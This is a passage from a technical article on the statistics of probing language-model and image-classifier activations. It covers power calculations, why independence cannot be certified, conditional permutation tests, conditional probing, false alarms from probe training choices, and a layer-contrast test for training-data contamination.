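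Akbari and colleagues also use the probe's accuracy on its own training data as evidence. As erasure progressed, the training accuracy of a network with five hidden layers fell to near chance. They argue that if a flexible probe can't even overfit, the two groups' codes must overlap. They acknowledge that this argument depends on how flexible the probe is. A large enough network could memorize labels that are independent of the codes, and a badly trained one could fail to fit labels that the codes determine.

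### How many examples would a faint signal need?

A power calculation shows what a failure to reject is worth. Cai and colleagues derive one for the CPC test when dependence is weak. Under their Theorem 3.3, z approximately follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on

−√n × δ / (4σ).

Here n is the number of test examples, σ² is the variance that equals 1/6 before corrections, and δ is the average of |L − L′| from the formula for the expected R.

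Suppose the best possible probe for a balanced concept is right 52.5% of the time and is equally confident about every statement. L is then 1.05 for the more likely label and 0.95 for the other. Two independent draws differ by 0.1 half of the time, so δ is 0.05. A test at the 0.05 level rejects when z is below −1.645. For this to happen 80% of the time, the curve must be centered at about −2.49:

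√n × 0.05 / (4 × 0.408) = 2.49, which gives n ≈ 6,600.

For the direct probe test, z is 2 × 0.025 × √n, so meeting the same requirement takes about 2,500 test examples. The difference is the factor of 8/3 from the earlier comparison. The number of examples needed rises quickly as the signal gets weaker.

| Best possible accuracy | Direct probe test | CPC test |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 620 | 1,650 |
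| 52.5% | 2,500 | 6,600 |
| 51% | 15,500 | 41,200 |
| 50.5% | 61,800 | 164,900 |

Graded scores can reduce the number of test examples needed if confidence varies between statements. With the narrow normal spread of probabilities from the earlier comparison and a best accuracy of 52.5%, a direct test of the AUC needs about 1,650 test examples and the CPC test needs about 3,300.

All of these figures assume an optimal classifier and don't count the examples needed to train it. The theorem requires the trained classifier to rank pairs almost exactly as the ideal score would. The difference between the two in the probability of ranking a true pair below a shifted one must shrink faster than 1/√n. Cai and colleagues call this their most stringent condition. For models with a fixed number of parameters, it typically holds when much more data is used for training than for testing, and their numerical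 example shows that it can also hold with an equal split.

A made-up case shows how far a real probe can fall short. Let the 4,096 coordinates be independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, and let truth shift the average activation slightly in a direction the researcher doesn't know. The probe's weights are the difference between the average activations of true and false training examples. If m is half the distance between the real class averages, the ideal probe's accuracy is Φ(m), and a probe trained on N examples has an accuracy of about

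Φ( m² / √(m² + 4,096/N) ).

An ideal accuracy of 52.5% means m is 0.063. A probe trained on 6,600 examples would be right only 50.2% of the time, and a direct test of it would need about 390,000 test examples to reach 80% power. Even with 100,000 training examples, its accuracy would be only 50.7%. A signal confined to a few coordinates would be much easier to learn with a suitable penalty on the weights. But if a weak signal is spread over the whole activation, failing to reject with a few thousand statements is almost no evidence against it.

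### Why no sample can certify independence

With enough data and a good classifier, a test can detect any particular kind of dependence. But it can't rule out every kind at once, as a thought experiment shows.

Suppose we record only whether each of 40 coordinates of the activation is positive or negative, and that all of the roughly 1.1 trillion combinations of signs are equally common. We toss a coin once for each combination and write the results in a table. If we define the concept as the table's entry for each activation, the activation determines the concept completely.

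Among 2,000 statements, the chance that at least two share a combination is about two in a million. If none do, each label is a separate coin toss, so the data look exactly like data in which the labels are independent of the activations. Any test that rejects 5% of the time under independence, however much computing power it uses, will therefore reject at most 5.0002% of the time here, averaged over all possible tables. With a few million statements, some would share a combination and their labels would always agree, but a table based on 80 coordinates would make the dependence practically undetectable again at that sample size.

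Cryptography gives an example where more data wouldn't help. A pseudorandom function computes a yes or a no from an input and a secret key. Cryptographers believe that no feasible algorithm can distinguish the outputs of a well-designed function from coin tosses without the key. If the concept were such a function of the activation, their mutual information would be a full bit, but any practical classifier would score 50%. With unlimited computing power, about 150 labeled examples would be enough to identify a 128-bit key, but the researcher might have to try up to 2¹²⁸ keys, which is infeasible in practice.

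A classifier can miss simpler functions too. Suppose a statement is true when an even number of a particular 40 of the 4,096 coordinates are positive. A neural network trained in the usual way would probably fail to learn this rule. Someone who guessed the form of the rule could find it with about 4,100 examples by solving a system of linear equations, even without knowing which 40 coordinates matter.

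Editing activations can scramble a concept without removing it, even though a language model is unlikely to encode truth in scrambled form on its own. Akbari and colleagues point out that an encoder is a fixed function, so if it only mixes the two groups' examples together, someone with access to the output may be able to reverse it. To erase the concept, the encoder has to give different inputs the same or nearly the same code.

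### Bounds on information

The coin-toss tables also show that no useful upper bound on mutual information works for every distribution. Suppose a procedure returns a number at least as large as the mutual information in 95% of samples, whatever the distribution. The mutual information for the tables is 1 bit, so the procedure must return at least 1 bit about 95% of the time. It can't distinguish these samples from independent ones, so it must return values this large just as often when the activations carry no information about the concept. For the same reason, an upper bound on the best achievable accuracy would have to be 100%.

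Every successful probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the activations and the concept. But McAllester and Stratos (2018) prove, in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, that a high-confidence lower bound that is valid for every distribution can't grow faster than the logarithm of the number of samples. The number of samples needed therefore grows exponentially with the information, as *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) puts it. This limit doesn't matter for a yes/no concept, which has at most 1 bit to find. If the concept is a whole text, certifying 30 bits would take on the order of 2³⁰ samples, or about a billion.

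Restricting the possible distributions makes it possible to put an upper bound on mutual information. In *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information*, Stefani, Huber and colleagues (2013) construct intervals that need no assumptions about the distribution or the sample size, as long as both variables have finitely many values. An activation of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each meets this condition, but it has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values, far too many for an informative interval. Rounding one coordinate to ten levels would make the method practical, but the interval would then apply only to that rounded coordinate.

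Akbari and colleagues instead assume that the dependence is smooth, so that similar codes have similar chances of belonging to each group. They argue that without some such limit, a complex enough function can make a finite sample of independent data look dependent. The assumption is plausible for many human concepts, but a sample can't confirm it, because data from a coin-toss table, which is as far from smooth as possible, look just like independent data.

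### What a researcher can claim

To make a defensible claim of absence, a researcher must state which classifiers the claim covers and how large an effect it excludes. This is easiest for probes that are already trained and frozen. Suppose the researcher tests several such probes on the same 10,000 balanced examples, and the best gets 50.8% right. Adding 1.645 standard errors, or 0.8 points, gives an upper bound of 51.6%, so the researcher can be 95% confident that none of these probes has a true accuracy above 51.6%.

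This bound needs no correction for the number of probes. The probe with the highest true accuracy has a true accuracy more than 0.8 points above its measured accuracy only 5% of the time, and its measured accuracy can't be higher than the highest measured accuracy among all the probes.

The same reasoning extends to a whole family of classifiers, including those that nobody has trained. The classifier that best fits the training data scores at least as high on that data as the classifier with the highest true accuracy. The highest training accuracy in the family, plus the same allowance for chance, is therefore an upper bound on the true accuracy of every member. With that allowance, the training accuracies of Akbari and colleagues would bound how accurately any network of that size and shape can predict the concept, if training had found the best fit. Nobody can be sure of that for neural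 networks, and their own probes scored at chance on codes that still contained gender.

For logistic regression, training does find the best fit, because the loss is bowl-shaped. The bound then limits how many bits of information a linear probe can use, and the problem is overfitting. With d weights and N examples, logistic regression appears to gain about d/(2N ln 2) bits even if the concept is independent of the activations. For 4,096 weights and 100,000 examples, that is 0.03 bits, as much as a probe with 60% accuracy really provides. Reducing the apparent gain to 0.0018 bits, equivalent to 52.5% accuracy, would take more than 1.6 million examples. If the researcher first reduced the activations to 50 directions, 20,000 examples would be enough, but the claim would then cover only probes that use those directions.

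Before seeing the results, the researcher should decide on practical grounds how small an effect must be to count as absent. Statisticians call this threshold an equivalence margin. With a margin of 2 points, the null hypothesis becomes that the probe's accuracy is at least 52%, and the researcher claims practical absence only if the upper confidence bound on accuracy falls below 52%. If the probe's true accuracy is 50%, the researcher needs about 3,900 test examples to have an 80% chance of meeting this criterion.

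A small sample makes an ordinary test of independence more likely to fail to reject, but it makes absence harder to claim in an equivalence test. The erased DIAL-MENTION code would fail an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points above the baseline for all three types of probe, although the HSIC test with 1,000 tweets never rejected independence.

In a study of chest X-rays, He and colleagues edit representations to remove whether the patient has a chest tube while still allowing a diagnosis of a collapsed lung. They fix in advance a margin for how much more their modified version of LEACE may leak about chest tubes than LEACE itself. Among patients with the same diagnosis, its leakage stayed within that margin, and it preserved more of the diagnostic information. This shows that the modified version is not much worse than LEACE, but not that either removed the concept, since chest tubes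 remained detectable after LEACE. He and colleagues also caution that zero measured leakage can mean that the attacking classifier failed to exploit the dependence, or that an average over groups of patients hid one group in which it succeeded.

A researcher can measure the power of the whole procedure, including training, by implanting a signal of known size:

1. Give the statements random labels, so that the activations are independent of them.
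2. Add a small vector to the activations of the statements labeled "yes". Its length determines how easy the signal is to read.
3. Train the classifier, run the test and record whether it rejects independence.
4. Repeat with new labels and new vectors.

Suppose a researcher implants a signal that an ideal probe could read with 52.5% accuracy, and the procedure detects it in 90 of 100 repetitions. Failing to reject for the real concept is then good evidence against a signal of that kind and size. A study of routing probes described in the next section uses this check. The detection rate applies only to the form of signal implanted. A procedure that finds every shift in the average activation may still miss a concept that depends on whether two coordinates have the same sign, so it helps to implant both kinds of signal.

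## How can one test whether activations add anything beyond simpler information?

A truth probe that works on the 2,000 statements may owe its success to something simple. True statements might be longer than false ones, or the model's own answer might already reveal the label. The researcher then wants to know whether activations still help someone who already has that simpler information, which we can call Z. The null hypothesis is that A and C are conditionally independent given Z, meaning that for every activation a and every value z,

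P(C = yes | A = a, Z = z) = P(C = yes | Z = z).

If Z is the full text of the statement, this null hypothesis is always true, because the text determines the activation. If Z is only the statement's length or the model's output, the hypothesis is nearly always false for a layer that preserves its input, because the activation determines the label and Z usually does not. As in an unconditional test, rejection shows only that a particular classifier could find the extra information. Conditional independence is more plausible for short summaries of a network's internals, which discard most of the input.

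### Why a plain shuffle fails

Suppose half of the statements are long and half are short, and that 80% of the long ones and 20% of the short ones are true. One coordinate of the activation is positive for 90% of the long statements and 10% of the short ones. Among statements of the same length, the coordinate is independent of truth.

The rule "answer yes when the coordinate is positive" is right for 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the long statements and 74% of the short ones. A plain shuffle of the labels gives many short statements the labels of long ones, so it breaks the link between truth and length as well as the link between truth and the activation. The shuffled accuracies center on 50%. With 400 held-out statements, the real accuracy is almost ten standard deviations higher, so the test rejects independence. Activations and truth are dependent, but the activation adds no information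 about truth beyond what length provides.

Shuffling labels only among statements of the same length fixes this. In every shuffled dataset, 80% of the long statements are still labeled true, so the shuffled accuracies center on 74% and the real accuracy no longer stands out. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this a local permutation test. It is valid for any test statistic if Z takes discrete values, such as "long" and "short".

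Z often doesn't fall into such groups. A researcher can sort lengths into bins, but a bin for statements of 12 to 30 words still contains longer and shorter ones. If the longer ones are more often true and the activation encodes length, truth and activation remain dependent within the bin. Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*, warn that a test using bins therefore loses its guarantee on false rejections. If Z is a long vector, every statement may have a different value. The test then can't swap any labels, so the p-value is always 1.

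### Two matched shuffles from 2026

Shuffling within groups is still an easy improvement when the researcher suspects one or a few particular confounds. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, had two language models solve reasoning questions step by step, and saved the activation at every generated token. They then copied each activation into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, and labeled the activation by whether this produced the right answer.

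Activations from early in the solution are labeled successful more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To check this, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained new probes. The table gives the average AUC over 25 tasks.

| Model | Real labels | Labels shuffled within each position |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.552 |
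| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.532 |

Position alone thus explains little of the probes' success, but question difficulty could explain more. If copying works more often for easy questions, a probe can do well by recognizing them, and shuffling labels between questions removes that advantage too. The shuffle also scatters the labels within each solution, where neighboring tokens probably often share an outcome. Repeating the shuffle many times would therefore not give a valid p-value, for the same reason that shuffling individual tokens doesn't.

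In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) matched on more features at once. They studied the matrix that turns a language model's last activation into a score for each possible next token. Each token has one row in this matrix, and they asked when in training the rows begin to reflect word categories, such as nouns for animals. The rows are weights, but the same method would work for activations.

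Common words, short words and words with large rows are easy to pick out, and any of these traits could coincide with a category. He et al. therefore shuffled the category labels only among tokens with similar frequency, length, row size, spacing and token type. They also compared the categories with matched random sets of tokens. About two of the 35 categories would be expected to beat the 95th percentile by chance. Linear probes for 33 categories beat it in both comparisons by step 512 of training Pythia-160M, and all 35 did by step 1,000.

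This design controls only for the properties on the list. If part of speech is not listed and a bin mixes nouns with verbs, a probe that only recognizes nouns will predict the real "animals" labels better than the shuffled ones, even though it cannot tell a dog from a table.

### No test works for every distribution

Better bins cannot solve the problem in general. Berrett and colleagues cite a theorem by Shah and Peters that applies to continuous variables. If a test falsely rejects at most 5% of the time for every conditionally independent distribution, it also rejects at most 5% of the time for every other distribution, so it has no useful power to detect conditional dependence.

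The reason is that a continuous Z can store extra information in its later digits. Suppose A and C are dependent given Z, and we replace the digits of Z from the 100th decimal place onward with the digits of A. No practical test can distinguish the altered data from the original, but Z now determines A, so A and C are conditionally independent given Z. A test that must not reject independence for the altered data therefore cannot reject it for the original data either.

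A valid test of whether activations and a concept are independent given simpler information Z can have any power only if it assumes something about how Z is related to the activations or the concept. Tests of ordinary independence don't need such an assumption, because shuffling controls false rejections whatever the distribution.

### Weighted shuffles

The conditional permutation test of Berrett and colleagues assumes that the researcher knows, at least approximately, how one of the two variables depends on Z. In the running example, the easier choice is the label, since estimating the probability of truth at each length is much simpler than estimating the distribution of 4,096 coordinates. The steps are:

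1. Estimate q(c | z), the probability of label c given Z = z, preferably from other data.
2. Give every reordering of the labels a weight, which is the product of q(new label | z) over all statements.
3. Draw M reorderings, each with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Compute the test statistic for the real order and for each reordering, repeating every step that used the labels.
5. Calculate the p-value with the usual formula.

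Take three statements whose lengths give them probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 of being true, and suppose exactly one is true.

| Labels | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| yes, no, no | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 76% |
| no, yes, no | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 19% |
| no, no, yes | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 5% |

A plain shuffle would draw each order a third of the time. The weighted shuffle usually gives the "yes" to the statement whose length makes it most likely to be true, which preserves the link between truth and length. For larger samples, Berrett and colleagues give a method for drawing orders with approximately the right probabilities.

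If q is correct and the null hypothesis holds, the real data and the reordered data are exchangeable, so the p-value is valid for any test statistic and any sample size. If q is somewhat wrong, the false-rejection rate can exceed the chosen level by an amount that depends on the error in q.

A researcher can also reorder the activations instead of the labels. Estimating q then requires no labels, which helps when labels are hard to get but the researcher can run any number of unlabeled statements through the model. Estimating q is practical when a dozen numbers summarize each activation, but hardly so for full activations.

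### Conditional probing

To test what activations add, most researchers compare two probes without permuting any data. The simplest method is to subtract the performance of a probe trained on baseline information, such as word vectors that ignore context, from the performance of a probe trained on the activations. This difference can be misleading if the activations contain only information that the baseline lacks. Suppose a layer encodes part of speech only for words used in an unusual way, such as "run" as a noun. Most words are used in their usual way, so a probe of this layer would do worse than a probe of word vectors, even though the layer adds information.

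*Conditional probing* avoids this by giving the baseline to both probes:

1. Train one probe on the baseline joined to the activation.
2. Train another on the baseline joined to a vector of zeros of the same length.
3. Subtract the second probe's held-out performance from the first's.

When performance is measured by log loss, the difference estimates how much usable information the activation adds to the baseline. The table gives results in bits for linear probes of ELMo's two contextual layers, with ELMo's context-free word vectors as the baseline.

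| Concept | Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Separate probes | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Part of speech | Conditional probing | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | Separate probes | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Grammatical relation | Conditional probing | 1.00 | 0.87 |

For parts of speech, conditional probing halves the gap between the layers. This supports much of Hewitt and Liang's explanation that words are easier to identify in the first layer. In RoBERTa, a deeper language model, part-of-speech information that the word vectors lack also lasts into later layers than separate probes indicate. Conditioning makes little difference for sentiment or named entities.

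### A gain without new information

A positive difference in conditional probing doesn't prove that the activation adds information in the ordinary sense. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives a small counterexample. An output score O is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the added variable is R = O². The model's answer has a 73.1% chance of being correct when O is −1 or 1, and a 50% chance when O is 0.

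Anyone who knows O can calculate R, so R adds no information. But a logistic regression on O alone can only give probabilities that steadily rise with O, steadily fall or stay constant, so they can't be high at both ends and low in the middle. Because the O values −1 and 1 are equally common and have the same probability of a correct answer, the best weight on O is zero. The regression then always predicts the overall rate of correct answers, 65.4%, for an average log loss of 0.645 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

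Once R is available, the regression can put all its weight on R and give exactly the right probabilities. The loss falls to 0.619 nats, a gain of 0.0257 nats before rounding. Neither more data nor padding the first probe with zeros would remove this gain, but a baseline probe that could square O would remove it completely. Adding random noise between −1 and 1 to R, so that it is no longer an exact copy of O², still leaves a gain of 0.0105 nats.

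The gain is in usable information, because a linear probe can get something from R that it could not get from O, but this is not evidence that R contains information absent from O.

### 308 false alarms in 600

Liang and colleagues wanted to know how often researchers would make this mistake with real networks. They studied image classifiers with routing signals, which are internal numbers that control, for example, which parts of the network process an image or how it mixes the results of earlier layers. These signals often help probes predict whether the classifier's answer is correct, but they may not add any information about errors beyond what is already in the classifier's output.

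To measure false alarms, Liang and colleagues built a benchmark in which the true answer is no:

1. They took six trained classifiers and split 10,000 test images into two halves.
2. On the first half, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts from a classifier's confidence whether its answer is correct, and froze it.
3. On the second half, they kept the real outputs and routing signals but drew new correctness labels at random, with the probabilities given by the frozen regression.
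4. They trained one probe on the output and the routing signals, and another on the output and zeros.

The new labels depend only on the confidence, so routing can't add anything beyond it. The criterion for a gain was that the 95% confidence intervals for the improvement in both log loss and Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities) were above zero.

When the output was the confidence alone, linear probes indicated a gain in none of 600 evaluations, while small neural networks with 64 hidden units indicated a gain in 308 evaluations. The networks' rate ranged from 8 to 100 out of 100 draws of the labels, depending on the classifier. Using probes with shuffled routing signals as the reference did not solve the problem, because the neural networks still indicated a gain from real routing in 16% of 1,920 evaluations over four descriptions of the output.

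These false alarms arose because the software, in choosing when to stop training, kept the version of each network with the best accuracy on validation data, although the comparison used log loss. Predicted probabilities of 51% and 99% count the same toward accuracy, so a network can reach its best accuracy long before its probabilities are good. The O² example can't explain the false alarms, because here even a logistic regression on the confidence can express the right rule.

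Liang and colleagues confirmed this by training each network for exactly 100 passes through the data and choosing among the same saved versions in two ways. "Excess loss" is how much worse the probe did than the frozen regression that generated the labels.

| Version chosen by | Reported gains | Excess loss, output only | Excess loss, with routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy | 50 of 120 | 0.0264 nats | 0.0144 nats |
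| Validation log loss | 0 of 120 | 0.0007 nats | 0.0080 nats |

Choosing the training pass by accuracy left the output-only probe badly undertrained, at pass 18 on average instead of 56, so adding the routing signals seemed to help. A separate implementation in other software showed the same pattern, with false alarms falling from 83 to 0. When random noise replaced the routing signals, false alarms fell from 80 to 0, so the apparent gain didn't depend on routing.

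### Few false alarms, and no power

Choosing by log loss removed all the false alarms from the comparison, but Liang and colleagues found that it also missed real signals. They implanted signals of known size in two settings, with 20 runs for each size. A signal of 0.005 nats is small but not negligible, since it is what a probe with 55% accuracy provides about a balanced yes/no label.

| Implanted signal | Comparison of losses | Conditional permutation test |
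|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 0 of 20 | 0 and 1 of 20 |
| About 0.005 nats | 0 and 0 of 20 | 11 and 10 of 20 |
| About 0.01 nats | 1 and 0 of 20 | 20 and 19 of 20 |

The probe fits some of the noise in the extra inputs, which raises the held-out loss. In the runs without a signal, the increase was 0.009 nats in one setting and 0.013 in the other. A signal of 0.005 nats is too small to offset this increase, so the average gain stayed negative even though the routing inputs were informative.

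In the conditional test, Liang and colleagues reassigned the routing signals among images 79 times, weighting the reassignments by an estimated model of how routing depends on the output, and retrained the probe each time. Each retrained probe has as many inputs as the real one, so the extra inputs reduce its performance by a similar amount. The real probe and the 79 retrained ones are all compared with the same output-only probe, which cancels out, so a badly trained baseline can't produce a small p-value.

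The type of probe still affects the test's power. With a linear probe, the conditional test detected the 0.005-nat signal in 191 of 200 runs in one setting and all 200 in the other. The implanted signal was a shift in a single coordinate, which is ideal for a linear probe. A neural network probe might do better on a more complicated signal.

On the benchmark where routing adds nothing, the conditional test rejected in 59 of 3,840 evaluations, or 1.5%. The low rate is reassuring, but it may not hold on other data, because the model of routing is only an estimate and the benchmark's labels all came from the same simple kind of rule.

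### Real errors, and a model that may be wrong

With the real correctness labels, the answer depends partly on that estimated model. Liang and colleagues tested 22 combinations of routing type, architecture and dataset, each with two probes and four descriptions of the output, for a total of 176 cases. They counted a case as positive if the test rejected at the 0.025 level for both scores in at least two training seeds.

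Twelve cases were positive. If each test had a 2.5% false-rejection rate and the seeds were independent, we would expect fewer than one by chance. But the seeds share test images and the same form of model for routing, so an error in that model could recur across seeds. All 12 positive cases used the DeiT architecture, and the routing model fitted somewhat worse for them than for the other cases.

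Liang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with two other models of how routing depends on the output. Eight of the 12 cases remained positive with both. The other four fell from two significant seeds to one. For comparison, they reran 24 similar cases from other architectures that had not been positive. None became positive, but 8 to 10 of their 72 tests rejected the null hypothesis, depending on the model. That rate is well above 2.5%, so either small amounts of extra information are common, or the estimated models are wrong often enough to matter.

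The evidence for the eight stable cases is moderately good, but the effects are small. Across all 12 positive cases, real routing lowered the loss by an average of 0.0012 to 0.0054 nats compared with the reassigned signals. None of the 12 met a further requirement that real routing beat random noise as an input, although a signal can be real without meeting it.

### Many surface features at once

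When many simple features could explain a probe's accuracy, researchers often train a probe on all of them together and test whether activations predict the concept better. *Excess Separability* uses this approach to study contamination, or whether a text was in the model's training data. Its control features include average word vectors, short strings of characters, text length and the probabilities that an unrelated language model assigns to the text.

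The obvious statistic is the activation probe's accuracy minus the control probe's, at the layer where the difference is largest. Simulations without any contamination show that this statistic can be misleading. The "layer contrast" in the table instead compares the activation probe's accuracy between layers.

| Number of control features | Control probe's accuracy | False rejections, accuracy difference | False rejections, layer contrast |
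|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 65.2% | 3% | 2% |
| 400 | 60.9% | 53% | 0% |
| 1,200 | 57.0% | 99% | 2.5% |

As in the routing experiments, a weak baseline makes activations look informative. Extra control features weaken the control probe when the sample is limited, because it is harder to learn which features are useful, so adding them as a precaution leads to more false rejections.

The layer contrast gives each layer a weight w, with the weights adding up to zero. The control probe's accuracy then cancels out:

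Σ w × (layer accuracy − control accuracy) = Σ w × layer accuracy.

The layer contrast adds the assumption that surface differences between the two sets of texts are equally easy to read at every layer. When surface differences became 50% easier to read with depth in the simulation, false rejections rose to 72%. A placebo comparison corrects for this. The researcher splits texts that the model has not seen into two groups that differ on the surface about as much as the original sets do, measures the layer contrast between these groups, and subtracts it from the original contrast. This brought false rejections back to 5%.

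The method computes its p-value from plain shuffles of the labels, which also break the link between the labels and the surface features. Only the placebo comparison can therefore control for those features.

### Retraining a probe in a millisecond

Each shuffle in *Excess Separability* needs a newly trained probe at every layer, which would normally be slow. The method uses ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. With X for the training activations, y for the labels coded as +1 and −1, and λ for the penalty, the weights are

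w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy.

Everything in front of y depends only on the activations. The predictions for held-out examples are likewise a matrix that depends only on the activations, multiplied by the training labels. The researcher computes this matrix once for each layer and data split, then multiplies it by each new set of shuffled labels. This gives exactly the same predictions as retraining the probe on each shuffle, as long as the penalty doesn't depend on the labels.

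With 1,000 texts per set and activations with 2,048 coordinates, building the matrix took 6.5 seconds and each shuffle took 1.19 milliseconds. Once the matrix is built, 2,000 shuffles take 2.4 seconds, compared with an estimated 1.9 hours without the shortcut. The shortcut would also work for the full reruns that cross-validation requires. It doesn't work for logistic regression, because the predictions are not a fixed matrix times the labels.

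### A significant result that disappears

On real models, the method found no defensible evidence of contamination. Four comparisons of texts from Pythia's training data with held-out texts from the same sources gave p-values of 0.94 or more. On WikiMIA, a popular benchmark whose two sets come from different periods, the control features alone separated the sets with 86% accuracy, so the method gives no verdict.

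The best test used a language model with 1.4 billion parameters whose developers had put a random subset of questions into its training data. Because the subset was random, the included and excluded questions should differ only by chance, and the control features separated them no better than guessing. For questions that appeared seven times in the training data, the first p-value was 0.0075.

The calculation of that p-value left out the noise in the placebo correction, which varies with how the researcher splits the unseen texts. Over eight random splits, the correction's standard deviation was 1.3 to 1.6 times that of the shuffled statistics. Including this noise raised the p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. For questions that appeared 50 times, the p-values were 0.21 and 0.08 even before this adjustment, although any trace of memorization should be stronger there.
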